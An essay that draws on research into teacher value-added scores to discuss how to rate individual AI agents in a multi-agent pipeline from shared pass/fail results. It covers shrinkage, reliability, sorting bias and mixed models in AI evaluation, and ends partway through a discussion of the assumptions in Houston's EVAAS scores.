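# Rating individual AI agents from shared results: what research on teacher value-added scores teaches

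## Value-added scores and agents in a pipeline

Many AI systems now split a job among several agents. An agent is a language model running inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, prompts and retries. A pipeline is a set of agents, tools or models that together produce one result. A simple software pipeline might have a planner that breaks a request into steps, a coder that writes the program, and a reviewer that checks it and sends back any faults. Tests then give the whole pipeline one mark per task, pass or fail. If the pipeline passes 73 of 100 tasks, what rating should the coder get?

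A pipeline's pass rate alone doesn't show how good each agent is. *AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline of five agents (planner, coder, tester, debugger and critic) and calculates the chance that a single pass through such a pipeline succeeds by multiplying the agents' individual chances of success. Three agents that each succeed 90% of the time give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. But a flawless planner and reviewer with a coder that succeeds 73% of the time give the same figure, and so does a flawless coder with two partners that each succeed about 85% of the time. The formula also leaves out repair. The debugger in AgentForge gets up to three tries at fixing the coder's work, so a pipeline with a good debugger can have a high pass rate even if its coder is bad.

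In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a pipeline that built whole applications from a request of about a sentence. It had a planner, a generator (which did the coder's job) and an evaluator. The engineer tried to simplify it by cutting a lot at once, but then could not restore the old performance or tell which parts had mattered. After that, the engineer removed one part at a time.

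Education researchers have worked on a version of the same problem for more than fifty years. A pupil's test result depends on the teacher, but also on the family, the school, earlier teachers and luck. A value-added score estimates the teacher's share, after adjusting for what the teacher had to work with.

### Where the scores came from

The term "value added" comes from the economics of production, where it means the amount by which each stage of production raises the value of an article (Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff 2015, *Value-Added Modeling*). In schools, the article is what a pupil knows and the stage is a year with a particular teacher. The economist Eric Hanushek brought the idea into education research. In *Teacher Characteristics and Gains in Student Achievement*, Hanushek (1971) asked whether teachers count, and attributed the ambiguous answers of earlier studies largely to the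 lack of accurate data on what each child had received. He assembled better data for third graders in one school district. Murnane (1975) then wrote a book on the subject, *The impact of school resources on the learning of inner city children*.

William Sanders, a statistician at the University of Tennessee's school of agriculture, turned this research method into an official rating system. *He's Got Your Number* (Hill, 2000) describes how this began. In 1982, when the governor wanted to pay the best teachers more, Sanders read a newspaper article arguing that nobody could measure teachers' effectiveness from test scores. He thought the article's reasons were poor, and he and a colleague, Robert McLean, wrote to the governor's office proposing a statistical method that an animal breeder at Cornell had developed.

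Animal breeders face a similar problem when they rate a bull by his daughters' milk, which also depends on the daughters' mothers, the feed and the farm. Sanders and McLean tried the method on three years of scores from Knox County. *The Tennessee Value-Added Assessment System (TVAAS)* (Sanders and Horn, 1994) reports that they found measurable differences between teachers, that the estimates tended to hold from year to year, and that they correlated very strongly with supervisors' opinions.

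Tennessee legislators then wrote the method into the state's Education Improvement Act, which took effect in July 1992. The first reports on individual teachers were due by July 1995. They had to use at least three years of data, and they went to the teacher, administrators and school board members, not to the public. Many teachers objected to a technique designed for farm animals. A 1995 review by the state comptroller's office raised two better objections, as Hill reports: the scores swung widely from year to year in ways administrators could not explain, and the model seemed to attribute all of a pupil's gain, or lack of it, to the teacher. Sanders replied that swings were normal in a new model and would shrink.

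The scores still spread. Phi Delta Kappan, a magazine for educators, dates their widespread use in research and policy to the early 2000s, and many states, helped by federal money, added them to teacher evaluations in the 2010s. The Congressional Research Service's *Value-Added Modeling for Teacher Effectiveness* (2012) describes Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion grant programme that required teacher evaluations to be based in significant part on pupils' growth, though no federal programme specifically required value-added models. Since federal law changed in 2015, school systems have less often tied serious consequences to the scores.

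### The basic equation

Researchers have estimated many versions, but most are variations on one line:

*this year's score = a + b × (last year's score) + c × (pupil traits) + teacher effect + error*

The constant *a* is a starting level that all pupils share. The number *b* is how much of last year's score carries over into this year's, typically 0.6 to 0.8 according to Koedel and colleagues. Some researchers fix it at 1, which turns the equation into a model of gains. Pupil traits are those the school district records, such as poverty, home language, special-education status or a recent change of school, and many researchers add features of the class and the school. The teacher effect is a single number added to the score of each of that teacher's pupils. The error covers everything else that affects the score, such as a cold on the day of the test or a run of lucky guesses.

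In an invented example that ignores traits, *a* is 20 and *b* is 0.7. A pupil who scored 60 last year has a predicted score of 20 + 42 = 62 this year. If the pupil scores 67, that is 5 points above the prediction. The teacher's estimated effect is the average of actual minus predicted scores across their 25 pupils, say 3 points. *Value-Added Measures in Education* (2015), a critical entry in an online notebook, describes the same steps of predicting, subtracting and averaging by teacher.

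The equation relies mostly on last year's score to account for everything that happened to the pupil before September, at home and at school, which nobody can measure directly. Koedel and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a rough approximation and that the strict conditions for it often fail. Last year's score also doesn't account for what happens after September. If a parent sees that a teacher is weak and does more at home to make up for it, the pupil's score rises and the equation attributes the gain to the teacher. In the same way, a debugger that fixes a bad coder's mistakes raises the coder's rating.

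A value-added score is also relative. The Congressional Research Service notes that analysts usually measure a teacher's effect against the average teacher in the same district, so a +3 in one district may not mean the same as a +3 in another. It also notes that the score doesn't show why a teacher does well. Choosing which student traits to adjust for is partly a policy decision. Adjusting for poverty protects teachers of poor children from blame for things outside their control, but it also builds in a lower expectation for those children.

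### Noise, bias and sorting

**Measurement error** is the part of a score that comes from chance and would change if the measurement were repeated. A bathroom scale may show 70.1, 70.6 and 69.8 kilos when the same person steps on it three times. A class average also varies by chance, and it varies more for one class of 15 than for five classes of 30 combined.

**Reliability** is the share of the spread in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences. Sanders and Horn borrow an example from IQ testing. True IQ has a variance (a standard measure of spread) of 225 in the population, and the test adds an error variance of 25, so reliability is 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.9. For someone who scores 130, the best guess at true IQ is 127, because part of an unusually high score is probably luck. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the average of 100 "shrinkage". If the error variance were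 also 225, reliability would fall to 0.5 and the best guess to 115.

**Bias** is error that goes in the same direction every time. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, a hundred weighings will average out the random variation, but the answer will still be two kilos too high. Collecting more data therefore reduces the measurement error in a rating but not the bias.

**Sorting** is non-random assignment, and it is the most likely cause of bias in a rating. A surgeon who takes the hardest cases can lose more patients than a mediocre colleague who takes easy ones. Koedel and colleagues describe a survey of Arizona elementary school principals, who considered parents' wishes and how a child got on with particular teachers and classmates when they made up classes. Sorting can bias a rating when principals go by something the equation leaves out, but the equation adjusts for anything that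 last year's scores already reflect.

### From classrooms to pipelines

The parts of the equation have fairly natural counterparts in AI evaluation.

| In a school | In a pipeline |
|---|---|
| Pupil | Task |
| Last year's score | Difficulty of the task |
| Teacher | Agent |
| School | Scaffold |
| This year's score | Pass or fail |

Here, the coder's value-added score is how much more often tasks pass with that coder than expected given the tasks' difficulty.

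Adjusting for a task's difficulty takes more work than adjusting for a pupil's score from last year, because a task has no test history. Evaluators have to infer its difficulty from how other agents did on it. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, using 166 public runs that each had a result for every task. In all of those runs, 27 of the tasks went unsolved. Bulut's model comes from the statistics of exams and treats each run as a pupil and each task as an exam question. The arithmetic is still close to the teacher version, since both separate the effect of the worker from the effect of the work. One difference is that the results are pass or fail instead of points, so Bulut adds up the effects on a log-odds scale. On that scale, an agent that is one unit better raises a 50% chance of success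 to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%.

The match between school and scaffold is looser. Both surround the worker with tools and rules, but a scaffold also controls what the model sees and how often it may retry. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a study on a benchmark for general AI assistants, found that changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Whether a model's rating can exclude its scaffold's effect is a separate dispute.

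Separating the effects of colleagues who teach the same pupils is harder still. Tennessee's system allowed for team teaching by having schools record the proportion of each subject for which each teacher was responsible. The Congressional Research Service noted that this is awkward when, for example, a pupil has both a classroom teacher and a special-education teacher, because someone must decide what fraction of the learning to credit to each. Work in a pipeline can't be divided into such fractions, because the coder depends on what the planner did.

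If the same planner, coder and reviewer handle every task together, the equation cannot separate their effects and can produce at most one score for the trio. Teachers get separate scores because each has different pupils, who move on to other teachers the next year. In a pipeline, someone has to deliberately change which agents work together.

### Where the comparison breaks

Reshuffling on purpose is much easier with software. No school can run the same year twice with the same children, but an engineer can copy an agent and run it on the same task many times. The public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, another benchmark that Bulut analysed, has five attempts at each task. So measurement error is a hard limit in schools, but for agents it depends mostly on how many runs the engineer can pay for.

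Rerunning a pipeline many times can be expensive. One run of the later version of the Anthropic pipeline, which built a music-production program, took about four hours and $124, so a hundred repeats would cost about $12,400. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, study how to score each agent's contribution to a finished piece of work, and they also warn that removing or replacing one agent can change what every later agent sees. If the planner is replaced, for example, the coder may work from a different plan.

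Evaluators can also remove sorting by giving every agent identical tasks. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program in stages, gives each agent the same starting code, specifications and hidden checks, and four hours per stage. But nine of its agents run in one scaffold, Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra runs in another, so comparing GPT-6 Astra with those nine mixes the effect of the model with that of the scaffold. Giving identical tasks also works only on a benchmark. Sorting returns when a company sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model.

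The last difference is that teachers are easier to rate over time. A teacher changes slowly, so three years of results can describe one individual. The company that hosts a model can change what runs under the same name without notice, so a rating from March may describe something that no longer exists in June. Scaffolds change too. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) lists three SWE-bench submissions, made on different dates, with the same named scaffold and the same named model. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

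### Four views and four disputes

There are roughly four views on rating individual teachers or agents from shared results. Some people think adjusted individual scores work well enough to use if the adjustment is good and there is enough data. Others think such scores should not decide anything about an individual. A third view, more common among engineers, favors experiments over adjustment: swapping components, rerunning the pipeline, and crediting each part with the difference it makes. This is sometimes done with the Shapley value, which averages that difference over every order in which the parts could be added. Still others would rate only the whole system, because they think the parts have no separate worth to measure. Much of the disagreement is about four factual questions: how much of a score is noise, how much harm non-random assignment of work does, whether partners' contributions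 can be separated at all (including a model's from its scaffold's), and how teachers, developers and agents respond to being scored.

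## The case for adjusted individual scores

Principals have to decide whom to hire, keep and promote whether or not they have a good measure of teaching. Economists who defend value-added scores, including Thomas Kane, Douglas Staiger, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff, begin their argument with this fact. They accept that the scores contain a lot of luck, but argue that a properly adjusted score still predicts how a teacher's next pupils will do better than the qualifications and seniority that schools mostly use.

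Teachers' qualifications predict very little about their performance. *Teacher Effects and Teacher-Related Policies*, a review by Jackson, Rockoff and Staiger that covers much of their own research, describes a study that grouped New York City's teachers by four types of certification, including one group without a proper certificate. The groups' value-added scores overlapped almost completely. Another study in the city surveyed new maths teachers on general intelligence, personality and belief in their own abilities, and together these predicted only about 10% of the differences in their performance. The best counterexample is Teach for America, which recruits people into teaching and rates applicants on eight criteria after two interviews. By the reviewers' calculation, those ratings could predict more than half of the variance in its teachers' scores, so a school that hired very carefully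 might need value-added scores less.

### From test results to a score

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, used about 18 million maths and English test results from one large urban school district, covering 2.5 million children in grades 3 to 8 between 1989 and 2009. They put every test on a common scale with an average score of 0 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. Their estimator has three steps.

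Chetty and colleagues begin by removing the part of each pupil's score that the pupil's traits predict. Besides last year's scores and the traits that districts usually record, they account for absences, suspensions, whether the child is repeating a grade, and class and school averages. If the best teachers tend to get the strongest pupils, a simple regression will credit some of the teachers' effect to the pupils' earlier scores, and subtracting the prediction will remove that part of the effect. Koedel and colleagues call this over-correcting. Chetty and colleagues avoid it by estimating the influence of each trait only from comparisons among pupils of the same teacher. In their district, scores calculated without this precaution had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals, so it made little difference.

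In the second step, Chetty and colleagues average the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores, over each class. That average contains the teacher's effect, each pupil's luck, and anything that affected the whole class, such as a dog barking outside during the test. A bigger class evens out the pupils' individual luck but not the class-wide events. Jackson and colleagues estimate that in a class of 20 to 30 pupils, only about a third of the variance in these averages reflects a lasting teacher effect.

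The third step turns the averages into a forecast. Chetty and colleagues predict the results of a teacher's class this year from those of the same teacher's classes in other years, and they estimate each year's weight from the data. Suppose a teacher's classes finished 4 points above prediction three years ago, 1 point above two years ago and 3 points above last year, and the best weights are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The forecast is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.75 = 1.3 points. This is lower than the plain average of 2.7 because the weights add up to less than 1, to account for the part of every past result that was luck and won't repeat.

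A teacher's score leaves out the year it is used to predict because otherwise the same luck would affect both sides of the comparison. If a teacher's 1995 class had an easy day, that would raise both the teacher's score and the 1995 results, and the score would seem to predict results it was partly based on. The problem gets worse with outcomes other than tests. Deeb (2021) explains in *A Framework for Using Value-Added in Regressions* that pupils with unmeasured advantages on a test probably also have unmeasured advantages in earning money later, so scores and earnings from the same pupils would rise together even if the teacher had no effect. Leaving the year out meant that teachers with only one year of data got no forecast, and they accounted for 9% of the otherwise usable pupil records.

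Chetty and colleagues also use data from later years, so a forecast for 1995 also draws on classes from 1996 onwards. This makes their forecasts more precise, but a principal making a decision in 1995 would not have had the later data.

### Why recent years count for more

Chetty and colleagues found that a teacher's recent classes predict better than older ones. Most earlier researchers had weighted all past classes equally because they assumed that a teacher's quality never changes. For elementary school maths, the correlation between a teacher's class averages was 0.43 for classes one year apart and 0.25 for classes seven years apart, and it stayed roughly level beyond that. If the only evidence is one class that finished 0.20 standard deviations above prediction, the forecast is 0.086 standard deviations if that class was last year and 0.05 if it was seven years ago.

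They call this change drift. The levelling off suggests that part of a teacher's effect is permanent and part is temporary. The temporary part could come from a new curriculum, a different teaching assignment or a change in skill. Jackson and colleagues report that a teacher's effect is only about half as persistent when the teacher changes schools as when the teacher stays in one.

An evaluator could apply the same three steps to a coder that has worked with different partners, and forecast its adjusted pass rate for next month from the other months. The leave-out rule applies here too. A team that tries ten coders on 100 tasks and keeps the best will overrate that coder by quoting its pass rate on the same tasks, since the top scorer has usually had some luck. Drift would probably come in jumps, when a host changes the model.

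### How much teachers differ

By this method, a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises pupils' scores by about 0.14 standard deviations in maths and 0.10 in English. One year with such a teacher would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th in maths or the 54th in English. Jackson and colleagues report a typical range of 0.1 to 0.2 across studies, which they call large compared with other things schools try. They suspect the effect is bigger in maths because children learn maths almost entirely at school but learn a lot of English elsewhere.

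The figures are less certain for elementary schools, where teachers have one class a year, so nobody can tell a lucky class from a good year for the teacher. Chetty and colleagues had to extrapolate from classes one or more years apart, which gave 0.163 in maths and 0.124 in English. Their lower bounds, which don't need the extrapolation, are 0.149 and 0.113, so extrapolating can't have raised the estimates much.

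A teacher's value-added score predicts more than pupils' test results. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) linked school records to tax records for more than a million children. Pupils of teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to go to college, earned more, and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Jackson and colleagues add that these pupils saved more and lived in better-off neighbourhoods. In North Carolina, high-school teachers' value-added scores in algebra and English also predicted which pupils dropped out and which planned to go to college three years later.

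This is probably the strongest evidence that the scores measure something worth having. It also mattered outside research. In 2012 a law firm retained Chetty to testify about the findings in *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit over the state's rules on teacher tenure and dismissal.

The evidence that teachers affect their pupils' adult lives has some problems. A teacher's effect on test scores falls by half or more within two years, so it is odd that effects on adult life should last. Jackson and colleagues suggest that later tests may simply cover other material, or that classmates catch up while the stronger pupils wait, but they say that nobody yet understands the fading well. Deeb points out that part of the effect on earnings could be indirect, for example if a good teacher in one year leads parents to look for good teachers afterwards. Deeb also shows that the usual calculations understate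 the uncertainty, because they treat value-added scores as known when they are estimates. In data on North Carolina third graders, the corrected margins of error were 37% to 70% wider. In simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true effect only 72% of the time. The correction makes the estimated effects on adult life less certain, but it gives no reason to think they are too high.

### Shrinkage

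The weights in the third step added up to less than 1, which pulls scores towards the average. This is the same shrinkage as in the IQ example, and a short calculation gives the right amount.

Write *y* for an agent's measured lead over the average agent, *m* for its true lead and *e* for luck, so that *y* = *m* + *e*. Say that true leads vary across agents with variance *V*, and that luck has variance *E*. An evaluator sees only *y*, and guesses the true lead by multiplying *y* by some number *k*. The error of the guess is

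*m* − *ky* = (1 − *k*)*m* − *ke*

If luck is unrelated to ability, the average squared error is

(1 − *k*)²*V* + *k*²*E*

Taking the score at face value (*k* = 1) gives an error of *E*. Ignoring it and calling every agent average (*k* = 0) gives *V*. The error is smallest where (1 − *k*)*V* = *kE*, which means

*k* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

This is the reliability, so the best guess is the measured lead multiplied by the reliability.

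Suppose agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so *V* is 25. One agent scores 10 points above average on 100 tasks. If its success rate is near 50%, the standard error (the standard deviation of the luck) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points, so *E* is also 25. Reliability is 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5, and the shrunken score is +5. On 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, reliability rises to 25 / (25 + 6.25) = 0.8, and the same 10-point lead shrinks only to +8.

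| Tasks | Standard error (points) | Reliability | Shrunken score for a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 0.2 | +2 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | +5 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.8 | +8 |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 0.94 | +9.4 |

With 100 tasks, shrinkage cuts the average squared error from 25 to 12.5, so the typical error falls from 5 points to about 3.5. Shrinkage can also change the ranking. An agent that leads by 7 points on 400 tasks has a shrunken score of +5.6, which puts it ahead of the agent that leads by 10 points on 100 tasks.

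Teachers' scores also include luck that affects a whole class at once. Chetty and colleagues show that if teacher quality doesn't drift, the luck variance for a single class is the class-wide part plus the individual part divided by the number of pupils, and averaging over several classes divides this total by the number of classes. Adding pupils to a class therefore helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the class-wide part. If a third of the variance of one class average reflects the teacher, as Jackson and colleagues estimate, reliability is 1/3 with one class, 3/5 with three and 4/5 with eight. For agents, the equivalent of a single class would be 100 tasks run on one afternoon while a shared tool was down, since the outage could affect all of them.

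Koedel and colleagues describe both a benefit and a cost of shrinkage. The benefit is clearest when researchers use the scores to explain another outcome, such as college attendance. Raw scores partly reflect luck on the test, which doesn't affect whether students go to college, so they make good teaching look less important than it is. Shrinkage corrects for that.

The drawback of shrinkage is that it biases individual estimates towards the average. An agent that is truly 10 points better than average will get an average rating of only +5 over many repeats of the 100-task test. The error is largest for the very best and very worst agents, which are the most important to identify. Shrinkage is right on average across all agents with a measured lead of 10 points, because most of them were partly lucky, but it underrates an agent whose true lead is 10 points. A teacher with three small classes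 could make the same complaint, because her score is shrunk more than that of a colleague with thirty.

The evaluator also has to choose which average to shrink towards. If a much stronger new model joins a pool of last year's models, shrinkage will pull its rating down towards theirs until it has run enough tasks. The evaluator must estimate the 5-point spread too, which is hard to do from a few agents.

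Koedel and colleagues note that researchers increasingly shrink teachers' scores toward the average, but that two studies found only limited gains in accuracy. One likely reason is that if all teachers have about the same amount of data, shrinkage moves every score by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Deciding with a noisy score

Critics often object that a teacher's score in one year correlates only modestly with the same teacher's score in the next. Kane and Staiger, as Jackson and colleagues report, think this is the wrong comparison. A school deciding whether to keep a teacher needs to know about the rest of the teacher's career, and next year's score is as noisy as this year's. If each year's score is a lasting effect plus independent noise, the correlation between one year's score and the lasting effect is the square root of the correlation between two single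 years. A year-to-year correlation of 0.36 implies a year-to-career correlation of 0.6. In several urban districts with at least six years of data, Kane and Staiger estimate the year-to-career correlation at 0.65 to 0.8 for maths and 0.55 to 0.7 for English. At those levels, more than three quarters of teachers who score at the 25th percentile in one year are below average over their careers.

Nearly a quarter don't, and a school that dismissed everyone at that level would lose some good teachers. Defenders compare this with what schools do now, which is to grant tenure to nearly everyone and lay people off by seniority when money runs short. One group of researchers simulated laying off 5% of New York City's teachers by value-added score instead. The teachers laid off would have been worse than those laid off by seniority by about 0.2 standard deviations of pupil achievement, so the district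 average would have been 0.01 standard deviations higher. Chetty and colleagues estimated that replacing the bottom 5% of teachers with average ones would be worth about $9,000 a year in pupils' future earnings when averaged over all classrooms, or about $180,000 for each classroom that gets a new teacher.

Some of the simulations go much further. In two papers, one by Staiger and Rockoff, a district maximises value-added by dismissing more than half of its teachers after their first year. The argument is that even one noisy year of scores is enough to identify large and lasting differences between teachers, while the loss from hiring a beginner, who teaches worse than average at first, soon passes. The economist Jesse Rothstein then allowed for the higher pay that schools would need to offer when the risk of dismissal was so high. The best dismissal rate fell below half, pay had to rise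 by about 5%, and average value-added rose by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with about 0.1 a year in the original calculations.

No district had tried any of this when Jackson and colleagues wrote their review. In the one real experiment, in New York City, researchers gave a random group of principals reports with their teachers' scores and let them use the reports as they liked. The principals revised their opinions, giving the scores about a fifth of the weight they gave their own earlier views. They gave more weight to precise scores and to scores of teachers they had known for less time. This is close to the weighting the shrinkage formula produces, though nobody had told them to use it. More low-scoring teachers left those schools, and pupils' test results improved slightly.

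The case for acting on a noisy score may be stronger for agents than for teachers, because a team that drops a good model by mistake can bring it back the next day. The main difficulty in switching is probably that the team has written its prompts and tools to suit the old model.

Jackson and colleagues caution that the data behind all of these results come from years when little depended on the scores, and that teachers may behave differently once their jobs depend on them.

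### Mixed models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have started to use the same statistics. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separates two things a benchmark score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions the test could have included. For a teacher, this is the difference between how last year's class did and how another class like it would do. Value-added scores are usually meant to measure the second. According to NIST's web summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

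The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. In their simplest form, such a model is one line:

*log-odds of a correct answer = the model's ability − the question's difficulty*

"Generalized" refers to the log-odds scale, which Bulut also used. "Mixed" means that the model combines fixed and random effects. The evaluator estimates fixed effects one by one, without assuming anything about how they are distributed. Random effects are assumed to come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, whose width the evaluator estimates from the data. That assumption causes shrinkage, which means that if only a few answers bear on a random effect, its estimate falls close to the average of the others.

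Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The accuracy estimates were about the same as simple averages, but the margins of error around generalized accuracy were narrower. The added precision comes from additional assumptions, such as the shape of the common distribution. The advantage holds only if these assumptions are roughly right, and evaluators can check some of them.

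The method also shows where the variation comes from. The models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, models tended to get a given question consistently right or wrong, and some questions were much harder than others. On the logic problems, a model's answer to the same question changed more from try to try. To get a better estimate, an evaluator should therefore add new questions for the tables, while repeating the old ones would help more for logic.

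The random effects that NIST describes are for the questions, so the shrinkage applies to estimates of question difficulty and not to the models' ratings. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies a similar idea to one fixed AI system, by treating its success rates on different tasks as draws from a common distribution. If an agent passes a task in five tries out of five, its true success rate is probably below 100%. If other tasks suggest a typical rate of 60%, and the evaluator gives that rate as much weight as five tries, the estimate is (5 + 3) / 10 = 80%. With five tries per task, the method closely matched reference results from 80 tries per task. The paper also treats prompt templates as tasks, to estimate with few tries how much an agent's performance depends on the wording of its instructions.

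Rating individual AI systems with a mixed model looks more like teacher value-added. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature journals. The analysis gives each reviewer a fixed effect and each paper a random effect, since some papers may be easier to criticise than others. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the best-rated human reviewer but were less often factually correct. For the comparison of correctness with GPT-5.2, the *p*-value (the chance of seeing a gap this large if there were no real difference) was 0.046 when the researchers averaged over each paper and below 0.001 in the mixed model, which used every point in the reviews. Because the reviewer effects are fixed, though, the estimate for a reviewer with little data isn't pulled towards the average.

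*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats the models as random effects too, which produces shrunken ratings and the same reliability ratio as for teachers. That ratio depends heavily on whether the scaffold is rated along with the model.

A mixed model with random effects assumes that better workers don't systematically get different work, an assumption Chetty and colleagues deliberately avoided in their first step. If a company sends its hardest requests to its strongest agent, that agent's results can look ordinary, and the mixed model will tend to rate both the agent and the requests as average.

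## The case against judging individuals by such scores

Critics of value-added scores usually accept that the scores contain some information. The economist Jesse Rothstein testified for Houston teachers who were suing over their scores. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) that he still agreed there was pretty good evidence that the scores correlate with teachers' real effects on test results. He and other critics object to judging an individual teacher by the score.

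Koedel and colleagues write that the most prominent concerns are that the scores may be biased and that they seem too unstable for high-stakes decisions. For both, they cite a 2010 paper by Eva Baker and nine other researchers. Other critics add that students' growth on one test reflects only part of good teaching, and that teachers can't contest a score they can't recompute.

### Right on average, wrong about individuals

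The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) reports that most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variability in test scores to teachers. Chetty and colleagues' estimate falls within this range. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so their teacher effect of 0.14 standard deviations in maths is about 2% of the variance. The association also says that a small share doesn't mean teachers have little effect.

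A small share is easy to distort, though. In *A Measured Approach*, Koretz (2008) describes a neighbourhood where many parents hired tutors or retaught difficult material themselves, as he did with his son's maths homework. He thinks the schools gained some credit they didn't deserve. If tutoring that the equation misses raises a class's results by 0.07 standard deviations, an average maths teacher will look half a standard deviation better than average. Collecting more years of data won't help if the next class has tutors too. The statisticians say that more data also won't correct models that undervalue teachers of particular kinds of pupils, and that margins of error stay large even with several years of data.

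Houston's rating bands show how luck alone can give average teachers low ratings. SAS, the software company that calculated the scores, divided each teacher's score by its standard error. A result between −1 and 1 counted as no detectable difference from average, a result from −2 to −1 as "below", and anything lower as "well below". Suppose 1,000 teachers are all exactly average and luck follows a bell curve. Without shrinkage, about 160 would get a result below −1 in a given year, including about 23 below −2. Shrinkage would reduce these numbers but not to zero.

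The bands also mix up how bad a teacher is with how much data there is, because they depend on the score divided by its standard error. A teacher who scores 3 points below average with a standard error of 2 gets −1.5, or "below". With more pupils and a standard error of 1, the same score gives −3, or "well below". As Rothstein pointed out in his report for the lawsuit, there is no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but they fall in different bands.

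Defenders reply that yearly performance figures in other occupations, such as baseball players' batting averages, are about as unstable, and employers use them anyway. They also point to Kane and Staiger's finding that one year's score predicts a teacher's career performance better than it predicts the next year's. These are good reasons for a district that has to lay off fifty teachers to use scores instead of seniority, but they do less to justify the decision to a good teacher who is one of the fifty. Defenders would say that mistakes also harm pupils, because keeping a bad teacher hurts every class that teacher has. I think much of the remaining disagreement is about how to weigh dismissing a good teacher against keeping a bad one, and better statistics won't settle that.

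The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2015), the largest professional body in the field, set eight technical requirements for using the scores and warned that most evaluations can't meet them. The requirements include valid tests, several years of data from enough pupils, and never using the scores alone (Education Week, 2015). In a reply, *AERA Sets a Low Bar for Teacher Evaluation* (2016), the research firm Mathematica argues that most models in use easily meet the requirements.

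Formally avoiding the use of scores alone doesn't guarantee much. Houston combined value-added scores with ratings of teaching practice and professional conduct. But from 2012 to 2014 pupil performance made up half of the total, and the district had a target for removing teachers with low scores. The judge wrote that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score.

### What a test leaves out

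Koretz thinks value-added models are a real improvement on rating teachers by their pupils' raw results, but he objects to the test scores that go into them. A test covers a small sample of a subject, and the sample may suit one teacher better than another. He imagines two equally good seventh-grade maths teachers, one who spends a lot of time on algebra and one who teaches mostly arithmetic. If the state's test measures basic skills, the algebra teacher will look worse.

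Ratings can also depend on the test's scale and timing. Nobody knows whether going from 500 to 540 on the SAT maths test takes as much learning as going from 700 to 740. On some scales the gap between strong and weak pupils grows with age, and on others it shrinks, so the choice of scale can change the ratings of teachers whose classes start at very different levels. States tend to test before the end of the school year, so a teacher's measured year includes the previous summer and the last weeks with the previous teacher. Studies listed in AERA's *Trending Topic Research File* suggest that the choice and timing of tests affect scores in practice. John Papay found low correlations between teachers' scores based on three reading tests in one district, and the timing of the tests contributed to the differences. A 2020 study of fall and spring tests elsewhere found similarly low correlations.

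Some good work doesn't show up on any test. The statisticians' examples are encouraging creativity and helping colleagues teach better. In an analysis of about 8,000 Massachusetts teachers published in Phi Delta Kappan, researchers calculated one value-added score from tests and another from attendance, grades and behaviour, and the two were not strongly correlated. Teachers with high non-test scores made pupils more likely to go to college at all, while those with high test-based scores made them more likely to go to a selective one.

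Chetty and colleagues found that teachers' effects on test scores predict their pupils' later earnings. But a school that kept only the teachers who raise test scores most would lose some who help pupils in other ways.

### The assumptions in EVAAS

Houston's scores came from SAS's Education Value-Added Assessment System, or EVAAS. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use EVAAS as an example of how a number can differ from the thing people take it to measure. Nobody can observe a teacher's effectiveness directly. SAS infers it from test results through a series of assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should state and test each one before they use the scores. In simplified form, the version of EVAAS that they analyse is

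*pupil's score = average score + effects of this year's and earlier teachers + error*

Each teacher's effect counts in proportion to their share of the pupil's teaching time. In an invented example, the average score is 50 and the pupil's fourth-grade teacher added 2 points. In fifth grade, one teacher with an effect of +3 had 60% of the time and another with an effect of −1 had 40%. The pupil's expected fifth-grade score is 50 + 2 + 1.8 − 0.4 = 53.4.

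The first assumption is that test results capture effectiveness at all. The second is that, apart from error, only teachers make a pupil's results differ from the average, so the equation leaves out tutors and parents. The third is that teaching time divides neatly into shares. SAS also assumes that teachers' effects follow a bell curve around zero, and it shrinks its estimates towards the average.

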